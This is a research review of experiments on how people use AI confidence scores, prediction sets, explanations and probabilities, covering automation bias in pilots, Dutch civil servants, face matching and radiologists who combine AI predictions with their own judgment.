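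A model may have a useful confidence score that its usual wording leaves out. An agency that uses a language model to summarise case files could lose the score, because a fluent summary can make every claim sound equally certain. Putting the score into words also depends on readers interpreting a phrase the same way the model uses it, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes how the two differ.

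In a long answer, one sentence may be reliable and the next a guess. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind uncertain words.

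None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The shading was meant to mark doubtful words, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Perhaps the unshaded words looked more trustworthy by contrast. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged but made people check less. People who saw these scores clicked on the AI's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. An agency that wants staff to consult the original file should therefore measure whether they do, as well as how often they agree with the system.

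The groups in this experiment saw different information as well as different formats. The shading came from the probability the model gave to each word, while the other scores came from asking the model to rate itself. A word can have a low probability just because a synonym would have fitted equally well, so shading doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful fact.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate, such as 90%. A short list means that the system is fairly sure, and a long one means that it is not. The usual way to build these lists is *conformal prediction*, which chooses a cut-off from past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. For each past case, the method subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. It then puts the *n* results in ascending order and takes the one at position

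*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th result is 0.85, the list for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A case with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% gets a list of two answers, and one with 95%, 3%, 1% and 1% gets a single answer.

If new cases resemble past ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's own probabilities are poorly calibrated. But the guarantee does not apply to each group of cases separately. A list that is right 92% of the time for nine tenths of families and 72% for the rest still meets the 90% target.

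Lists are most useful when a question has many possible answers, such as when an official must choose which of a dozen services to offer a family. If the question is yes-or-no and the list includes both answers, the official learns only that the system can't rule out either one.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared these variable-length lists with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the variable-length lists, which suggests that they could use the length as a sign of uncertainty.

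Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results when people labelled images. On easy images, the lists were no better than showing the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes worse. The lists had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when they were short, but an agency can't count on the 90% guarantee for such images.

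In a study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) with 2,751 participants, people did better when they had to choose from the AI system's list of answers than when they could choose any answer. Those who could choose any answer evidently went outside the list too often when it contained the right one. But a person may know something that rules out every listed answer, and requiring them to choose from the list would prevent them from acting on it.

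### Explanations beside a score

An explanation can help people check a recommendation or just make it more persuasive. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. They asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them an AI's answer, and then added either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after people saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

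A second experiment, in which 100 people worked on similar puzzles, compared explanations with a display of the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right 60% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probabilities. These groups were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, with no significant differences between them. When the AI was wrong, people who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups also had different AI models.

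The probabilities contained more information than people used. The researchers tested a rule that used the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and the participant's answer otherwise. They calculated that this rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants. They worked out the rule after the experiment, so it may be less accurate on new puzzles.

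Explanations did much better in the third experiment, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw beside the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

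The language model's explanations helped people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, but people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong ones. A likely reason for the contrast with the puzzles is that readers can check a written argument against a written question more easily than they can verify a description of a visual pattern. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

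Being able to check the AI's sources may matter more than the explanation. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people could open the two documents behind each of the AI's verdicts. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and the certainty score. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they used the verdict, how confident they were or how much they trusted the system.

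The documents probably made the explanations less necessary. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Explanations replaced some of the reading without clearly affecting people's choices. This could save an official time, but it is risky if the explanation misstates the documents.

People relied on 62.6% of verdicts with a certainty score above 50% and 46.5% of those with a score below it. Half of the verdicts were wrong at each level, so following the more certain ones brought no benefit. The claims themselves may explain part of the difference in reliance, since each claim always appeared with the same score.

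Scores had much less influence in the trivia tournament that *AI, Take the Wheel* describes. Teams of experienced players answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. They mentioned the scores as a reason for only 2.2% of their decisions, and 52.3% of those decisions were right. They mentioned agreement between the AIs for 54.8% of decisions. The scores may have influenced players who didn't mention them, but players had good reason to be wary. The 16 systems came from different developers, and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. On one question, a system was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine was carbon, while another gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87% confidence.

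Agreement was a better guide than the scores, but it also misled teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Explanations helped most when they pointed to specific clues in the question, and players were then 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. An agency that buys tools from several vendors would face the same problem with scores and need to put them on a common scale before asking staff to compare them.

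## Experiments on automation bias, including with civil servants

In the 1990s, psychologists studied *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it, in aircraft cockpits. It is now a common worry about officials who work with AI. Most of the experiments don't give participants a confidence score, so the results can show when people stop checking a system, but not whether a good score would lead them to check it in the right cases.

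### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who had a computer aid with students who had only their instruments. Each of the 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. Their main job was to follow a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of the students had the aid, which announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

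The flights contained 100 events, and the aid gave the right instruction for 88, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. An *omission error* is missing an event because the aid did not announce it. A *commission error* is carrying out an instruction that the other instruments contradict. Skitka gives the averages in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
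|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid made more errors than those without it on the events where it failed, but did better overall. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events the aid got wrong. Following the aid every time would have given 88 correct responses, and the students who had it did hardly better. They caught fewer than half of its 12 errors and got five events wrong that it had handled correctly.

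On average, these students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges followed more. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about omission errors, because these errors have several causes, and the usual remedies of training and new procedures don't address all of them.

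The students knew only that the aid was imperfect. A confidence score beside each instruction might have helped them decide which ones to check against the gauges. It would not have prevented omission errors, because in those cases the aid gave no instruction to score. The same problem arises in any public agency whose tool flags some cases and gives the rest no score.

In a second experiment, Skitka and her co-workers tried several remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Adding a co-pilot, displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, and telling students they must verify instructions all made no significant difference. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, but they missed unannounced events about as often.

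Professional pilots made commission errors too. In simulated flights that Aviation Today (2000) describes, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. On a later questionnaire, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to justify shutting down an engine.

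People who obey a wrong instruction may never have looked at the other evidence, or may have looked and trusted the machine more. Skitka tested the second possibility with a written scenario in which a computer indicated a problem in one engine and the gauges indicated it was in the other. The 70 students read how often each source was right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time) and chose which engine to shut down. They generally sided with the more reliable source, and when the sources were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer.

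This part of the early research is the closest to weighted advice, because students saw a reliability figure for each source before every choice. It suggests that commission errors come mainly from failing to check other sources of information. But the students made hypothetical choices and did not have to watch gauges while steering with a joystick.

In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, people again showed no general preference for the computer. They leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something, even when that source was less reliable. Automated warnings usually call for action, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a preference for acting. An official who investigates every family with a high score could be showing automation bias or a preference for acting.

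### Three measures that share a name

Skitka and her co-authors measured automation bias by counting how often people accepted wrong advice when better evidence was available. Other researchers test whether people follow a machine more readily than a human adviser who gives the same advice. Agarwal and colleagues use the term to mean giving the machine's evidence too much weight relative to one's own. A person can be biased on one of these measures and not on another. For example, someone who believes every adviser, human or machine, will often accept wrong advice from machines but won't follow them more readily than people.

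In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 professionals who screen job applications to assess two invented résumés, one of them unsuitable for the job. Some recruiters received a recommendation from an algorithm, some received one from a human expert, and some received none. They trusted the human expert's recommendations more, but when the algorithm recommended the unsuitable candidate, they favoured that candidate over the suitable one. Their decisions therefore suggest automation bias, even though their trust ratings suggest an aversion to algorithms. The experiment varied the source and soundness of the recommendations but not their confidence, so it can't show whether a low confidence score would have made recruiters more cautious.

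### Dutch school boards and civil servants

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared machine advice with human advice. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written review by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for her likely performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. All read that the scores were 95% accurate.

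The three teachers' scores were always 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with a 4 never had the worst review. Participants therefore had to choose between following the scores and following the written reviews. The table shows the share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
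| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. The differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. The two experiments with citizens could have missed a modest bias. Their pooled odds ratio was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.48, so the data are compatible with an algorithm raising the share from 10.5% to about 15%.

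The responses in the first experiment can indicate some automation bias, none at all, or neglect of the algorithm, depending on which of the three measures we apply. About one participant in nine followed the algorithm against a better review. This could count as automation bias in those individuals, although the task had no right answer to show whether the advice was wrong. However, 77% dismissed the teacher with the worst review despite a score that was supposedly 95% accurate. If they believed that figure, they gave the score too little weight, unless they thought the reviews were about as accurate.

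The 95% accuracy figure is hard to interpret, however, because it is unclear what counts as an accurate prediction on a ten-point scale. Participants may also have doubted the figure, and some may have thought it unfair to dismiss a well-reviewed teacher because of a number.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors defer to machines because they have used reliable ones for years, while their own participants had little such experience. They warn that officials may become more deferential as they get used to AI. A review by Lyell and Coiera offers some support for this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the review found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

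The layout of the task may matter as much as experience. The Dutch participants saw the reviews and scores side by side in a small table, so noticing the conflict took no effort. Skitka's students also showed no bias when both sources were in front of them. A call screener who must open several old files to find evidence against a score is more like the students with the joystick, so the Dutch results are weak evidence of how that screener would behave.

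Participants saw a kind of weight, since the researchers modelled the score on COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. But they saw no confidence figure for individual scores, and the lowest score was always 4, so the experiments can't show whether people would have followed a 1 more readily than a 4, or a reliable score more readily than a doubtful one.

### Names and stereotypes

The second and third Dutch experiments also tested *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. The teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. The table again gives the share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

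| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among citizens, the overall share rose from 8.6% for the Dutch surname to 12.3% for the Moroccan one, a difference that was significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.08). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively whether it comes from a human or an algorithm, but the evidence about algorithms is weak. Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the scores. The gap was one percentage point among those who thought an algorithm had. The two gaps did not differ significantly, so the data don't show that algorithms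 reduce this selectivity either.

Another weakness of the design is that only the teacher with the lowest score ever had a Moroccan surname. The results would look the same if some participants were more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. To distinguish this from an effect on how participants used the score, an experiment would also need to give the Moroccan surname to a teacher with a high score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite experiments by Green and Chen, in which members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one. Those participants saw both high and low scores, so the experiments are better evidence that the stereotype affected how people used the score.

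The civil servants showed the reverse pattern and were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They took part just after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities had used a self-learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select benefit claims for checking. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with a migration background, and demanded repayments that ran to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey ran from 2 to 22 February.

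Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations. Civil servants' training might protect them from prejudice, but other research has found discrimination by highly educated officials. The participants might have hidden their prejudices, especially since the government owned the organisation that ran the survey. The researchers find it most plausible that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the participants mentioned the scandal.

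That explanation also fits the result on automation bias. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, not a significant difference. But those who had known may also have differed in other ways, such as seniority or interest in technology. The civil servants were also older than the citizens on average (55 versus 47), and all of them saw the version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best review. Without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, nobody can tell how much of the difference the scandal caused or how long any effect lasted.

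### Military targets, job applicants and borrowers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft. They gave a first answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Recording the first answer shows whether people switched, which the Dutch experiments could not show.

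People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. However, they couldn't assign knowledge of AI at random, so other differences between these people may explain part of the pattern. An agency would be taking a risk if it assumed that a short course on AI would teach its staff to rely on it appropriately, since a little knowledge could make them rely on it too much.

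Participants also responded to a description of how competent the adviser was. This description is only a crude weight, because it is the same for every aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the public had answered at least about two years earlier, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots.

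The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied decisions closer to those of a public agency in an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked them to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. According to the Centre's own account (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it.

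In an earlier account with a different emphasis, EU Policy Lab (2024) states that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts can be true, since someone who ignores all advice follows fair and biased advice equally often, but they suggest different problems. If overseers accept biased recommendations, an agency should worry about the system's influence. If they mostly disregard the system, their own prejudices matter more, and a fairer system can't do much to correct them.

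This experiment varied the fairness of the recommendations, not their confidence. A confidence score probably would not have helped the professionals spot the biased system. A system that has learned from biased hiring decisions may predict such decisions accurately and with high confidence, so a high score would not show that its advice was fair.

### Verdicts and scores in face matching

Several experiments on face recognition do show people a score. In one of them, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a highly accurate system. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Some participants saw the system's similarity score, and others saw only whether it classified the pair as a match.

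The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The score gave people a better sense of when they might be wrong without improving their decisions. The system was right about every pair and no participant was, so overruling it was always a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether a score would help someone catch a false match. A similarity score also measures only how alike two images are, not how often pairs with that score show the same person.

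Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested a simulated system that made errors. People did better with its decisions than without them, but consistently worse than the system alone. In one test, the system erred only on pairs that people working alone judged correctly more than 89% of the time. Participants still often failed to correct these errors, and they overruled many correct decisions. They couldn't tell from the decisions alone which ones to doubt, so the result shows the need for a useful confidence score but not whether people would have used one.

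A score can also sway people when it contains no information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which 149 participants compared a picture of a perpetrator with three candidates whom face recognition had supposedly found. None of the three was the perpetrator. In one task, the researchers gave the candidates random confidence scores, and in another they added irrelevant biographical details. As the title indicates, these additions affected both how people perceived the faces and what they decided.

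In this case, the score can stop being separate evidence. An officer who compares two faces after seeing a high score may find them more alike because of it, and then count the resemblance as independent confirmation. That would be a form of signal dependence neglect that no calculation could undo, since the officer no longer has an opinion formed without the score to combine with it. Recording a judgment before seeing the score would preserve one. In real searches, the software looks through a database for the most similar faces, so an innocent person can always get a high score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

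Distrusting advice may do little to protect people from its influence. Privacy SOS, a website summarising an experiment by Howard and co-authors, reports that 18% of volunteers would not trust another person to identify someone, while 9% would not trust a computer. Labels still influenced the decisions of volunteers who distrusted their source. As with the recruiters, people's stated trust was a poor guide to how the advice affected them. Because these volunteers saw labels, the experiment shows that a verdict can sway people, but not how a graded score would affect them.

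### When people stop answering "I don't know"

An official can often say there isn't enough information to decide, rather than accept or reject a recommendation. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects the use of that option. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

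In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat that used stored wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added a payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
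|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, payment with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people had access to the AI, payment made them ask it less often and raised their accuracy. They asked about 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. Payment also made them somewhat more willing to decline in the two experiments with reminders, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this.

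Paid participants still did worse with AI. The figures in the table imply that they lost about six cents per question on average, compared with around one cent for those without it. Under these rules, the best policy is for participants to answer only when their chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were 74% confident on average, compared with 38% for those without. People who are 74% confident should answer, so their main mistake was overconfidence. Larger payments might not correct it if they still believed the AI's answers.

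Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI could not have been sensible, because its advice was usually wrong. However, participants did not know that the researchers had selected questions to make the model fail, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot could reasonably expect it to know more about a film than they did. The researchers found that several leading models often got all but the hardest question right. But people with AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it, so the advice must have replaced some right answers that they would otherwise have given.

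The AI's short answers came without a confidence score, so the experiments show what can happen when a system doesn't show its uncertainty. A low score might have led more people to decline to answer, as first-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. That would depend on whether scores were lower on the questions the model got wrong. If the model had given its invented answers with 90% confidence, the score could have made people even less willing to admit they didn't know.

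## Radiologists given probabilities: how experts weigh a system's view against their own

Most experiments on automation bias gave people a verdict or an instruction without showing how sure the system was. Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI system's probability for each disease, and also recorded what the radiologists thought without it. This let them estimate how much weight the radiologists gave to the system's view and to their own. The August 2026 version of their paper is the closest study of how professionals combine the two.

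### The experiment

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they used a slider to report the probability of each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The two broad conditions in the main analysis are a clouded area in the lung and an abnormality of the heart or central chest.

Depending on the experimental condition, radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI used only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked. Before they started, participants learned how well the AI had performed in earlier research and saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions.

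The researchers arranged the sessions in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients each in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients each, first without the AI and then with it.

Having the same radiologist read a case more than once shows how their assessment changes, but they might remember a prediction they saw earlier. The two-week gaps between sessions seem to have prevented this. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

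Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists who had at least ten years' experience. The specialists read every case with its clinical history, and a condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

### Where the probabilities helped and where they harmed

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 for ranking patients with a condition above those without it, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its prediction with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88, better than 86% of them.

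When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between its estimates and theirs shrank by 18%. But their average error did not change significantly. It was 0.226 without the AI and 0.229 with it, measured as the distance between the reported probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 1. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI. Seeing the clinical history lowered the error by 0.009.

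The average effect was flat because the AI's probabilities helped in some cases and hurt in others. They improved accuracy when the AI made a confident prediction that a condition was absent (a probability below 20%). Mid-range predictions worsened both the radiologists' own probabilities and their follow-up decisions. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

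The last of these patterns may be partly an illusion. A radiologist who reports 5% on one reading will often report a somewhat higher figure on another, whether or not an AI is used. Most patients with such low estimates don't have the condition, so the other reading will look less accurate on average. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this, because that prediction is the same in both readings.

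The error measure is another reason for caution, because it penalises justified uncertainty. If a patient really has a 30% chance of a condition, a radiologist who corrects an estimate of 10% to 30% raises their expected error from 0.34 to 0.42. Two other results suggest that the harm from uncertain predictions was real. The pattern remained when the researchers measured the distance from the specialists' average probability, which doesn't penalise a correct 30%. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the prediction optimally with their own assessment would have lowered them.

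### Estimating the weights

Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combined the two sources with an equation in log odds:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds in the radiologist's own view)

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*), and the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to the information they already have. If *b* is below *d*, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which is called automation neglect.

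The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they saw, and give it a weight of *b* = 0.26, against *d* = 0.88 for their own assessment. Two versions that allow for overlap between the two fit significantly worse. The more complete of them still gives the AI less weight, with *b* = 0.53 and *d* = 1.02.

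Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 25%, and the AI makes a prediction that is six times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends at 38%. Judging by their follow-up decisions, the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed case, which implies following up when the probability is above 33%. The AI has therefore changed the decision. If its evidence was entirely new, the correct probability is 67%, and the radiologist made the right choice despite moving too little. But the follow-up is a mistake if the radiologist had already taken all of that evidence from the X-ray, because the correct probability is then still 25%.

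Underweighting alone can't cause such a mistake, because it leaves people short of the right answer. The proof requires *d* to be exactly 1. The researchers treat their estimate of 0.88 as close enough, but a *d* of 0.88 can itself cause small errors. It would turn an estimate of 25% into 28% even if the AI added nothing.

Signal dependence neglect can do more harm because it can move people in the wrong direction. Imagine a condition that 15% of patients have, and an X-ray that makes a radiologist 80% sure of it. The AI gives 40%. Taken alone, this supports the diagnosis because it is well above 15%. But if the AI usually gives much higher figures for similar X-rays that do show the condition, 40% is a reason for doubt. The radiologist should lower their estimate, but someone who treats the AI's figure as independent evidence will raise it.

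The researchers sorted readings by how this mistake would affect someone who gave both sources full weight. The last two columns show how the AI's prediction changed the average error, so negative figures are improvements.

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
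| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, averaging about +0.002. Ideal use would have lowered the error by about 0.077, or roughly a third. Some of that gain would come from correcting the radiologists' own estimates, which averaged 23%, while the specialists found the conditions in only about 15% of cases. The sorting also relies on the radiologists' unaided reports, so chance variation between readings may exaggerate the contrast. The fitted model predicts changes in the same directions as those observed, but much smaller, at −0.018, +0.001 and +0.023.

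The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. After Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated each radiologist's reports to match how often they were right, the version with double counting still fitted best by a wide margin. But the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own view. Much of the apparent neglect of the AI may therefore come from radiologists reporting badly calibrated probabilities.

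The AI's predictions also seem to have been too high. In the first arrangement of the sessions, they averaged about 31%, roughly twice the rate at which the specialists found the conditions. A radiologist who took a prediction of 40% at face value could have made an error without double-counting any evidence. The paper's models don't test this explanation, because they estimate the strength of the AI's evidence from actual outcomes. The researchers leave open whether the errors come from faulty reasoning or from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

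### Results from other experiments

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the same 227 radiologists, so the paper isn't an independent replication. Across 15 conditions, most of them usually absent, the radiologists agreed with the specialists 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. Radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated in this sense gained about 0.5 percentage points more, which is as large as the average gain. This link was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

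An experiment with lay people also points to overconfidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked participants to judge whether statements were true after showing them an AI's probability. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to copy it. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to participants overestimating how good their own information was, because participants gave the AI's predictions about the right weight. Telling them that the AI is reliable would therefore not correct their main mistake.

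Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested the equation. They showed 377 people 160 faces each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21, before and after showing them an AI's verdict, which came without a probability. The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants' first estimates 61% of the time. Participants gave the AI's verdict a weight of 0.51 and their own view a weight of 0.78, so they also underweighted the AI.

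But the equation described their behaviour poorly. It predicts that people who are nearly certain will hardly change their estimate, but they changed it most when the AI contradicted them. A simpler rule fitted much better. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI's verdict agrees with it and otherwise move it part of the way to 50%. If someone gives a 2% chance that a person is over 21 and then sees the verdict "over 21", the equation predicts a new estimate of about 8%, while the simpler rule predicts 29%. The equation was the better description for about a third of participants.

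Kovach and colleagues found hints of the same pattern in the radiologists' data. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 therefore describe average behaviour reasonably well, but may not predict well what happens when a confident expert and a confident system disagree. Half of the participants in the face experiment also knew how often the AI was right about each age group, but this hardly changed their responses.

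### Splitting the cases

If experts can't combine an AI's predictions with their own judgment well, an organisation can decide whether the expert, the AI or both should handle each case. Agarwal and colleagues compared these three options for radiologists at each level of the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its predictions helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Since the AI saved them no time, there was rarely a reason to use both.

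The best way to split cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how the cost of a missed diagnosis compares with the cost of a radiologist's time, which the researchers put at $10 per patient. For clouded areas in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case alone, the most accurate split would reduce errors and save $4.90 of their time per patient.

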